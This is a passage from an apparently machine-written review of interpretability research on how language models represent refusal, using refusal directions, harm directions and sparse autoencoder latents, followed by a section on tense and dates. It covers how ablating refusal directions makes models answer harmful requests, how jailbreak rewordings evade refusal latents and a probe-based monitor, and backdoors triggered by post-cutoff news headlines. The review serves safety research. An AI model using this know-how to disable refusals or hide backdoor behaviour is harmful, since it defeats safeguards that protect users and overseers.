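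An optimised direction is cleaner by this standard than the difference in means. Removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the sums

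λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which the basis vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to each other and no λ is negative (nor are all of them zero). With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them.

Let b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). Suppose that harmless requests lie at (0, 0), harmful ones lie at (3, 3), and the model refuses whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 4. Adding a vector as long as (3, 3) to a harmless request raises the sum to about 4.2 if the vector points along b₁ or b₂, and to 6 if it points along the diagonal between them. Removing the component along b₁ or b₂ from a harmful request lowers the sum from 6 to 3, and removing the component along the diagonal lowers it to 0. Directions in between give intermediate values, so for every direction from b₁ to b₂, adding the vector makes the model refuse a harmless request and removing the component stops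 it from refusing a harmful one.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in real models, and tested them by sampling 256 directions from each cone. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped sharply beyond four. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, larger ones supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

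A cone of refusal directions is weak evidence on its own that refusal has several components. In the example, every harmful request lies at the same point, and the model's decision depends on a single number, the sum of the coordinates. Many directions control refusal only because they have a component along the diagonal.

### Representational independence

Two orthogonal directions, b₁ and b₂, can still belong to one mechanism. Suppose an early layer writes 3 along b₁, and a later layer reads that value and writes 3 along b₂. Removing the b₁ component in the early layer then also removes the b₂ component. If separate computations write the two values, removing the b₁ component leaves the b₂ component at 3.

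Wollschläger and colleagues found the first kind of dependence in practice. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

cos(x, v) = cos(x with u removed, v)

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. In the first cosine, x is the activation from a normal run. In the second, it comes from a run in which u is removed at every layer, so the comparison also catches indirect effects.

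They found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still controlled refusal. Each was independent of the difference in means and of every direction found before it, although later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the model refused less as the researchers removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more reduced refusal further than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce this gain.

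This is much better evidence for several components than the cones are. In the example, removing the diagonal also removes everything a harmful request has along b₁ and b₂, so neither is independent of the difference in means. The only independent direction in that plane runs from (0, 0) towards (1, −1), and it has no effect on the sum. A model that worked like the example would therefore have no second, independent refusal direction. One weakness is that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which they generated by intervening on the difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

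### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Refusal might also happen in two steps, with the model first representing a request as harmful and then refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which one step occurs without the other, where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one (over-refusal).

At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for wrongly refused requests were closer to those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they were closer to those for refused harmful requests. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the first position therefore seem to represent mainly harmfulness, and those at the second mainly refusal. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the model might instead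 have misjudged the harmfulness of these requests by the end of the prompt.

To decide between these readings, they computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot tell them apart. Their "reply inversion" test describes a request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a word that normally begins a refusal now means that the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with two requests:

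| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The second row is more informative, because the "No" after adding the refusal direction in the first row could be either a judgement or a refusal. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it in the second row should have left "Certainly" in place. Instead the model switched to "No", which is the wrong answer about a bomb but a typical way to start a refusal.

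*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar split in models trained to reason before they answer. When a model was asked to classify requests as safe or unsafe, steering it away from compliance made it reply that it could not assist, while steering it away from perceived harmfulness made it call the request safe. *Differentiated Directional Intervention* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) likewise divides the single refusal direction into one for detecting harm and one for refusing.

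Several studies also report a large angle between the harm and refusal directions. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the angle depends on depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27, and five model families showed the same overall structure. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that the harm direction was nearly at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal at every layer. That change was small in the middle layers, where harm was easiest to detect, and much larger in the late ones.

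These angles are weaker evidence than the inversion test because they depend on how the activations are collected. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed two directions in four small chat models, both by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. One used the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens of the request, and the other used only the last token of the prompt. Both separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, yet they were about 73° apart. The directions Zhao and colleagues compared also come from different token positions, so the choice of position may account for part of the angle between them.

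Llorente-Saguer also tested harm detection, without relying on angles, in versions of the models that other developers had altered to remove the refusal direction. Harmful requests were as easy to detect in these versions as in the originals. The probability that a random harmful request ranked above a random harmless one differed by at most 0.003. The altered models therefore still carried the information that a request was harmful.

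Chua and colleagues found that in one type of successful jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), activations in a late layer were high along the harmfulness direction and low along the refusal direction. In another type, the pattern was reversed. The second type is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction alone determines whether the model refuses, because the model complied even though that direction was active.

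### How one direction can control several components

Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses. But the dimensionality of refusal depends on how many independent ways activations vary between requests that the model refuses, and on whether those differences affect the refusal. The following table compares the earlier example with one that has two kinds of harmful request. In both examples, harmless requests lie at (0, 0) and the model refuses when the coordinates add up to more than 4.

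| | All harmful requests at (3, 3) | Half at (6, 0), half at (0, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Harmless requests after adding it | Sum 6: refuses | Sum 6: refuses |
| Harmful requests after removing the diagonal | Sum 0: answers | Sum 0: answers |
| Harmful requests after removing b₁ only | Sum 3: answers | Sum 0 for half, 6 for the other half: answers only the first half |

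Harmful requests differ from harmless ones along one dimension in the first case and along two in the second, but adding or removing the difference in means has the same effect in both. The results differ only in the last row, which shows the effect of removing something narrower than the difference in means. Removing the diagonal in the second case takes away only the combination of coordinates that the model's decision depends on, so the two kinds of request remain distinguishable, at (3, −3) and (−3, 3).

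*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes how refusal in real models could come to depend on one direction. In its three-stage account, the early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn that signal into the words of a refusal. Many different reasons for refusing can then feed into one direction, so changing the signal there changes the outcome, whatever the reason was.

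*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence for such a bottleneck. At the token just before the reply, activations in four models varied along about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at positions inside the request in the three models measured there. In one of the models, OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests. Swapping more of the model's representation of moral content had a growing effect on its moral judgements, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the swap included a single direction for harm.

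This helps explain why refusal is so easy to change without much effect on the model's other abilities. But about three quarters of what drove refusal in these swaps was outside the moral representation, so the harm direction is far from a full explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal also depended on a broader range of moral content than harm alone.

The components may also affect how a model refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions that separated each group from neutral questions were about 75° apart. That angle is a rough estimate because each group had only ten prompts. Even within the same contrast, their harmful-request direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with the difference in means.

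Their steering experiment is more convincing. They added the difference in means for harmful requests to the activations on questions about the model. The model still refused most of these questions, but its use of words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, likewise found that different refusal directions have much the same effect on how often a model refuses and mainly change the style of refusal.

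An SAE would treat the two cases in the table differently. If every harmful request is at (3, 3), one latent along the diagonal can reconstruct them all. If half are at (6, 0) and half at (0, 6), a wide enough SAE would do better with a separate latent for each kind, as in the punctuation example. The refusal direction would then be the average of two decoder vectors, and neither latent alone would represent refusal.

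## Refusal in sparse autoencoder latents

How many latents an SAE uses for refusal depends partly on the language model and partly on the SAE's training text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and changed only the text.

### Web text and chat data

One study trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents and identical settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance with 57 active latents per token, while the web-text SAE explained 75% with 75 active latents. On web text, the web-text SAE was ahead by a similar margin.

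These general scores give little warning of how much the two SAEs differ on refusal. To compare them, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and computed, for each latent i,

Δzᵢ = (average of zᵢ on harmful instructions) − (average of zᵢ on harmless instructions)

Because the decoder is linear, the SAE's version of the refusal direction is the sum of Δzᵢdᵢ over all latents. They ranked the latents by the size of Δzᵢ, kept the first k, and fitted new coefficients to bring their sum as close as possible to the true refusal direction. One latent from the chat SAE came at least as close as 32 latents from the web-text SAE. The top three latents in each were:

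| SAE | Latent | Δz | Where it fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat data | 25840 | +1.55 | End of harmful requests, just before a refusal |
| Chat data | 16770 | +0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| Chat data | 11816 | −0.79 | End of harmless instructions |
| Web text | 9542 | +1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| Web text | 26531 | +0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
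| Web text | 12276 | −0.84 | End of harmless instructions |

In the web-text SAE, the latent whose decoder vector was closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent mentions of harm. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the SAE learned a latent for harmful subject matter in general because it is common enough in web text, while harmful instructions are so rare there that a separate latent for them would hardly reduce the loss.

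The text used to train the SAE mattered more than the model that produced the activations. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

Even the chat SAE had more than one latent for refusal. One was general and another leaned towards sexual content, with a separate latent for the harmless side, as one would expect when latents can't be negative. When the researchers removed the general latent's decoder direction from the activations, the model refused slightly less often than when they removed the refusal direction itself. This is good evidence that the decoder direction affects refusal. But removing it also removes what other latents contribute along it, so the result does not show that refusal depends on this latent alone. The experiment covered only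 one small model, with one SAE per dataset.

In an earlier forum report, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, researchers rebuilt a refusal direction for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini from two latents. Based on the texts that activate them most, they consider both latents related to refusal, though one seems to respond more to apologies. Two other ways of choosing latents led to the same pair. They doubt that the result is robust, because the rebuilt direction worked less well with more or fewer latents and they tested it on only 100 requests.

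### Harm latents and refusal latents

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the reasons for a refusal from the refusal itself. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs that others had trained on the base versions. Among latents whose decoder vectors point roughly along the refusal direction, they selected those with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply begins with "I", as in "I cannot help". They repeated this for each of seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm.

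Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were selected for every category. Yeo and colleagues call these refusal latents and the others harm latents. The refusal latents were most active on the template tokens after the request, while the harm latents tended to respond to particular words in it. One harm latent, labelled "risky behavior", fired on "overdosing", for example. Changing the refusal latents affected refusal more than changing the harm latents did, even when the harm latents came from the same category as the request. In Llama, changing the harm latents alone had little effect.

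If harm latents feed into refusal latents, suppressing the harm latents should make the refusal latents less active. Yeo and colleagues tested this and compared the result with suppressing a random set of latents a hundred times as large:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in refusal latents, harm latents suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Drop in refusal latents, random latents suppressed | 5% | 19% |
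| Drop in probability of "I", harm latents suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in probability of "I", random latents suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

They also compared harmful requests reworded to seem innocent with plain versions that the model refused. In Llama, when the model answered the reworded request, the refusal latents were 40% less active than on the plain version and the harm latents only 10% less. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In Gemma the drops were 73% and 49%, so the rewording also affected the latents that respond to harm. When the rewording failed to get an answer, the refusal latents were only 18% less active in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

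The main weakness is that Yeo and colleagues sorted the latents by the number of categories in which each appeared, so a latent for harm in general would count as a refusal latent. The automatic labels do not clearly distinguish the two either, since one of the refusal latents in Llama is labeled "references to advertising and promotional content".

Yeo and colleagues trained a probe on the refusal latents to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to reworded harmful requests that the model had answered. The probe grouped 85% of these with the harmless requests in Gemma and 66% in Llama, while a probe on the full activations did so for 52% in Gemma and 3% in Llama. Yeo and colleagues count the higher figures as a success because they wanted to predict whether the model would refuse, but a monitor that used the same probe to catch misuse would miss those requests.

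### Latents that become active when others are suppressed

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, searched the same two models for small sets of latents that turned a refusal into an answer when ablated together. Across 861 harmful requests, these sets contained 110 different latents in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. The counts are not comparable because the search considered up to 20 times as many candidates per layer in Gemma.

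Of the latents the search selected, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the requests for which it had selected them. When Prakash and colleagues left these latents out, the intervention failed in more than a third of the cases where it had worked in Llama and almost two-thirds in Gemma, even though setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. They conclude that suppressing the active latents causes inactive ones to activate and take over their role.

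The earlier toy model, in which the refusal score starts at −3, shows why such backups are easy to miss. Suppose that on harmful requests latent A adds 6, while latent B is inactive when A is active and adds 4 once A is removed.

| Latents ablated | Score | Refusals of harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 95% |
| B | 3 | 95% |
| A | 1 | 73% |
| A and B | −3 | 5% |

Ablating one latent at a time would make B seem unrelated to refusal and A seem to have only a modest effect on it. B also never fires on ordinary traffic.

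It is less clear whether real models have backups of this kind. In Llama, 74% of the silent latents switched on at template tokens, nearly all of them at the marker that opens the text. Llama's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the latents that switched on at the opening marker can't depend on what the user asks and must be responding to the intervention itself. Yeo and colleagues excluded this position from their own search because it comes before the request and its activations are abnormally large.

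The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better. Its silent latents fired on a wide range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of their activity. Prakash and colleagues also amplified these latents on harmless requests. Gemma then described meditation as "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and when they amplified the latents further, it refused to discuss meditation. Amplification in Llama produced only a few stray instances of "no".

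A control with the same number of randomly chosen active latents had no effect in Llama and affected only five requests in Gemma, so the search did find latents that matter for refusal. What they represent is less clear, because most of them in both models have labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also assigned Llama's latents to types of harm based on the requests that activated them, but these assignments agreed with human judgements of the latents only 13% of the time.

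### Eleven kinds of refusal

The experiments so far concern harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are unclear or that they can't carry out. Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat:

| Group | Categories | Usual reason given when they steered Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and content policy | General safety (two datasets), hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, professional advice | Harm, illegality or ethics |
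| Limits of the model | Unsupported requests, questions that treat the model as a person | It is only a text-based AI |
| Unclear requests | Incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer | It does not understand, or cannot do this |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that look unsafe | Harm, illegality or ethics |

Each category's direction is the difference in means between 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity reached 0.92 for hate speech and crime, and was −0.06 for over-refusal and incomplete requests. Sampling error can't explain the differences between categories, since directions from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.97.

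A typical cosine similarity of about 0.5 is only weak evidence that all refusals share a component, because all the directions except the one for over-refusal start from the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If that average and the category averages were all equally far apart, any three of them would form an equilateral triangle. Any two directions starting from the harmless average would then be 60° apart, which is a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The groupings are more informative, since the directions for safety and content policy resemble each other much more than they resemble those for unclear requests or the model's limits.

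Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The test set had 100 requests that the model should decline and 100 harmless ones. At the strongest setting in Gemma, steering along any direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones, so refusal rates could hardly differ between directions. At a more moderate setting, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 38% for three of the directions to 82% for the professional advice direction.

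Most of that range seems to reflect how strongly each direction acts at a given setting. Eight of the directions had a setting at which over-refusal was between 59% and 71%, and at those settings Gemma refused 95–100% of the requests it should decline. So the trade-off looks similar across directions, as Joad and colleagues argue. The test is not very sensitive, though, because Gemma already refused at least 89% of the requests it should decline at the weakest setting.

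The reasons the models gave for refusing depended more on the direction. When Gemma was steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, every refusal mentioned the limits of an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals cited an unclear request. The effect was less consistent in the other models. In Llama, the most common reason under the first direction was safety, at 48%.

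When Joad and colleagues removed a direction built from harmful requests, Gemma refused at most 15% of the requests in each safety category but still refused 34–45% of those that were unclear or beyond its abilities. This suggests that some refusals depend on components that the safety direction does not capture. However, the result depends heavily on which requests define the direction. In another test, directions built from single categories changed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals.

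### A shared core and a specialised tail

To find out which latents lie behind these directions, Joad and colleagues read SAEs at the token just before the reply. They gave each latent a separation score for each category:

score = (share of correctly refused requests on which the latent fires) − (share of correctly answered harmless requests on which it fires)

A latent that fires on 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.8. The comparison excludes requests that the model wrongly refused or wrongly answered, so that its mistakes don't distort the score. The score doesn't reflect how strongly a latent fires, so a latent that is always active but ten times stronger before a refusal scores zero. It also doesn't measure whether the latent affects the reply. Joad and colleagues tested that separately by averaging the decoder vectors of the K highest-scoring latents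 and steering the model along the averaged vector.

In tests with every number of latents from 1 to 15, steering worked best with about ten. With fewer it was unstable, and with more the lower-ranked latents added noise. Averaging could produce this pattern even if the ten latents are imperfect copies of the same thing rather than ten parts of refusal. Suppose each decoder vector has length 1 and consists of a shared refusal component of 0.5 plus a component of 0.87 that is unrelated to refusal and different for every latent. One such vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the refusal component. In the average of ten, the shared component is still 0.5, but the unrelated ones partly cancel and shrink to 0.87/√10, or about 0.27. The similarity rises to 0.88, so ten latents can steer better than one.

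Steering with these averages raised both refusals and over-refusals, as steering with the dense directions did, and random latents had a much weaker effect. The method was less precise in Llama, where steering with the crime latents at the strongest setting made the model refuse 98% of the harmless requests but only 59% of those it should refuse.

Joad and colleagues also checked whether the latents account for the dense directions. For each request, they summed the decoder vectors of the top refusal latents, weighted by the latents' values, and compared the result with the dense direction for the request's category. The average cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.97, so a small group of latents captures most of each direction.

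They take this as a sign that the categories share many latents and differ mainly in how strongly each one is active, but the match alone doesn't show that. The directions for over-refusal and incomplete requests are nearly at right angles. The latent sums for these categories have cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.85 with their respective directions, or angles of about 14° and 32°, so the two sums must be at least about 45° apart. The sums could combine the same latents in different proportions or use largely different latents.

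Joad and colleagues found direct evidence that the categories share latents. They ranked all 16,384 latents of an SAE separately for each category and kept the top 1,000. At the layer where they computed the dense directions, 893 latents were on all eleven lists. They describe these as a reusable core, with a tail of latents that belong to only one or a few categories.

The size of this core is doubtful. Most latents probably never fire at this one position, so their scores are exactly zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents have positive scores, latents tied at zero fill the rest of each list, and a sorting program could easily pick the same ones every time. Larger overlaps also don't always correspond to more similar directions. Hate speech and questions that treat the model as a person share 936 latents, although their directions have a similarity of only 0.42. Hate speech and one of the general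 safety categories share only 771, although their directions have a similarity of 0.88.

The ten highest-scoring latents give better evidence for a shared core and a tail of more specialized latents. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label these latents and found seven that recurred across datasets, including ones for harmful content and disinformation. Others appeared only for one kind of request, such as coercive messages or translation of audio that the model can't hear. Even the recurring latents received different labels depending on the examples. GPT-4 described latent 550 as public communications meant to cause harm when given requests from all the datasets, but as requests for an unsupported medium when given requests from only one. Using that dataset alone would have given the latent too narrow a label.

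### A single latent that writes the opening word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides the best case for a single latent. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many about events after the model's training data ends. The model declined to answer 147, usually with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". So "refusal" here means admitting ignorance, and Kazei did not test whether it shares a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

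Kazei used one of the Qwen-Scope SAEs, which has 32,768 latents, on the model's last layer. Kazei ranked the latents by their relation to refusal in three ways, and only latent 2191 was in the top eight each time. It fired on every refusal, and its decoder vector promotes the word "as" in several spellings and in Chinese. Kazei then took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added this vector to the activation at the end of each prompt. When the vector was added strongly enough, all 30 replies began with a typical refusal phrase, compared with none before the intervention.

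Among the latents that accompany refusal in this model, Kazei found only one, 2191, that made the model write the opening word. Other latents correlated with refusal almost as well but had no such effect. For example, a latent for apologies fired on 97% of refusals, but amplifying it produced no apologies.

Only about a third of the steered replies were refusals. The rest began with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then answered the question. Kazei obtained the same proportion of refusals by starting the reply with the opening phrase, without changing the activations. The latent therefore controls the first token, and whether the reply becomes a refusal depends on how the model continues from there. The latent is also a poor detector of refusal, because it fired on 49% of the questions that the model answered wrongly.

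Kazei also pushed the model in the opposite direction on questions it had declined. With a moderate push along a probe's direction, only 40% of the replies were still refusals, and most of the others were wrong answers. Pushing along latent 2191 gave similar results. So this model usually needs the right opening to refuse, but it doesn't always refuse after producing that opening.

Using the last layer makes this kind of result more likely. Only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication convert that layer's output into scores for each possible next word, so latents there are naturally close to words. As Kazei notes, the experiment shows where the model writes the opening, but not how earlier layers determine it. The SAE also explained only about half of the variance in these activations.

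The difference between how a reply begins and whether the model refuses also matters for the other studies. Yeo et al. and Prakash et al. both selected latents using the probability that the first word is "I". They then checked complete replies with a classifier, which guards against counting a changed first word as a changed decision. But their selection method may still favour latents that affect how a refusal begins over latents that represent why the model refuses.

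### Several parts, backups or a split by the SAE

There are three plausible reasons for refusal to be spread over several latents. The model may use several different components, such as recognising harm and producing a refusal. It may keep backups that do the same job when the usual mechanism fails. Or the model may have a single feature that the SAE has divided. Counting latents can't distinguish these possibilities, but interventions and comparisons between SAEs can:

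| Experiment | Several parts | Backups | Split by the SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a better SAE on the same model | The parts stay separate | The backups remain | The pieces merge or divide differently |
| Suppress one latent and watch the others | Those that depend on it become less active | Silent ones switch on, and later layers write more of the refusal signal | Latents may change, but later layers write nothing new |
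| Change each latent separately | The replies change in different ways | Removing one does little, removing all does a lot | The same change occurs, on different requests |

The comparison by Kissane and colleagues is an example of the first experiment. They kept the model the same and changed the SAE's training text, and refusal went from being spread over more than 32 latents to having one good latent. Most of the original spread therefore came from the SAE. This casts some doubt on the large numbers of latents that Prakash and colleagues found, since they used SAEs trained on base models. Yeo and colleagues give another reason for caution. Training the Gemma SAEs further on chat data raised the similarity between the true refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98, but they did not repeat their search with the improved SAEs and suggest this for future work.

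A poor SAE can't account for everything, though. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal with dense directions, without using an SAE. The suppression experiment by Yeo and colleagues also supports this separation, because suppressing the harm latents made the refusal latents less active. Backups would have become more active, and pieces of one feature would not be expected to fire in sequence, with harm latents responding to words in the request and refusal latents at its end. Of the three explanations, the one that refusal has several parts has the best support from independent methods.

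The evidence for backups is the hardest to interpret, because absorption can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, the general latent was inactive on the input p + c. If an intervention removes c and leaves p, the general latent's value rises from 0 to 1. This looks like a backup switching on, but p was present all along and the model has not compensated for anything. An SAE that keeps only the k largest values can produce a similar effect, since removing one latent makes room for another. This top-k effect can't explain the result in Gemma, where each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, but absorption can still occur there.

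Measuring what the later layers add to the residual stream would settle whether the model has backups or the SAE only makes it look that way. If the model has backups, those layers should add more of the refusal signal after the suppression than they do in a normal run. If the SAE is responsible, their output should not increase, even though new latents appear to switch on. Wollschläger and colleagues found, without an SAE, that removing several independent directions reduced refusal more than removing one. That result is equally consistent with backups and with separate parts that all contribute in a normal run, because they did not measure whether the remaining directions became more active.

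## Tense, dates and planning horizon in language models

Refusal is a behaviour, so researchers can check for it by reading the model's reply. Time is harder to pin down, because "temporality" covers at least four different concepts:

| Sense | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical tense | Does the verb refer to the past, the present or the future? | "barked" or "will bark" |
| Calendar position | Which day, month or year is this? | "Tuesday", "March", "1987" |
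| Training cut-off | Did this happen after the model's training data ends? | A headline about an election that the model has never read about |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead does a plan or decision reach? | "this afternoon" or "in a decade" |

One of the four can easily occur without another. A history book might say of 1944 that "the war will end within a year", which is in the future tense but describes an event long before any model's cut-off. A latent for the future tense would therefore be a poor detector of events after the cut-off, even if it detected tense perfectly.

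Safety researchers care most about the cut-off and the planning horizon. Training data describes only past events, so a model that recognises that an event happened after its cut-off has a clue that it is no longer in training. Someone could use that clue to trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models with backdoors that were triggered by news headlines from after the cut-off. Probes on the models' activations distinguished past from future events with 90% accuracy, and steering with a vector for the date changed how often the backdoor activated. Ordinary safety fine-tuning effectively removed these backdoors, although the models were of modest size.

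A model's planning horizon affects which actions look worthwhile. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, point out that a model could optimise over a different horizon from the one it presents to users, which would be hard to detect from its answers alone. Such a model would be much easier to monitor if a single latent represented the horizon.

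### Latents for grammatical tense

Most SAE experiments on time that change latents and measure the effect concern tense. An informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small model, used openings such as "While the teacher was talking, the student", which call for a past-tense verb, and the same openings with "is" in place of "was". The experimenter set chosen latents to their values from the "was" version and all others to their values from the "is" version. Using the "was" values for about 1,000 of some 590,000 latents was enough to restore the model's full preference for past-tense verbs.

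That figure overstates how many latents tense occupies at any one point in the model. The SAEs covered several locations in every layer, so the figure counts the same information again at each stage as it moves from "was" to the end of the prompt. At one early location, a pair of latents that fired on "was" and "is" pushed the model towards the wrong tense, and a second pair that fired on the same two words cancelled the effect. The latents' labels did not show this difference. However, the dips towards the wrong tense disappeared when the experimenter set latents to zero instead of swapping their values, so they may reflect the method more than the model.

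In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied tense in Llama 3.1 8B. They corrupted the words that carry tense, then restored the model's activations at one place at a time. The results suggested that the layers around 16 were the most important. They then looked for latents in layers 15 and 16 that resembled words such as "did" and "will" and helped a probe classify tense. They kept those that improved the model's accuracy on 30 practice questions for each tense.

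The test questions were multiple choice. One asked the model to complete "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" with "barks", "barked" or "will bark". Tumurchuluun and colleagues multiplied the values of each set of latents by a fixed factor and measured accuracy on 500 English questions per tense:

| Change to the latents | Past questions | Present questions | Future questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
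| None | 81% | 39% | 77% |
| Past set × 5, layer 15 | 84% | 36% | 85% |
| Future set × 5, layer 15 | 83% | 38% | 87% |
| Present set × 5, both layers | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| Past set × 0, both layers | 78% | 40% | 73% |
| Present set × 0, both layers | 81% | 37% | 76% |
| Future set × 0, both layers | 81% | 39% | 75% |

The largest gain in accuracy was 11 points, on questions about the present, where the model had started only a little above the 33% expected from guessing. The same change lowered accuracy on questions about the past by 9 points. Amplifying the past set in layer 15 helped more on questions about the future (8 points) than on questions about the past (3 points).

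The overlap between the sets partly explains this. The past set has 6 latents, the present set has 11, and the future set has 24, including every latent in the other two. So many of these latents seem to respond to tense in general rather than to one tense. The test may also blur the differences, because each question contains verbs in all three tenses. Amplifying a latent that responds to tense could simply make the three options easier to tell apart.

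Setting all 24 latents in the future set to zero lowered accuracy on future questions by only 2 points. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that tense is partly distributed and that other latents make up for the loss. That is plausible, but they did not check whether other latents became more active. The sets may also have missed latents that matter, since selection on 30 questions is noisy. Either way, these experiments do not support the completeness claim for a single tense latent, because removing whole sets did not remove the ability to answer the questions.

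The choice of SAE also strongly affected accuracy. Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained their own SAE on text in seven languages, and inserting it into the model barely changed accuracy. With a public SAE from the LLaMA Scope collection, accuracy fell to between 9% and 14% before they changed any latents. In German, amplifying the sets of latents found in English improved accuracy for the past and present, but hardly at all for the future.

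### Days and months as circles

Calendar concepts give a clearer reason why one latent might not be enough. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day a has the coordinates

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

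which gives the following positions:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding a day means turning by one seventh of a full circle. If Monday is day 0, Saturday is day 5, and three such turns from Saturday go past Sunday and Monday to Tuesday.

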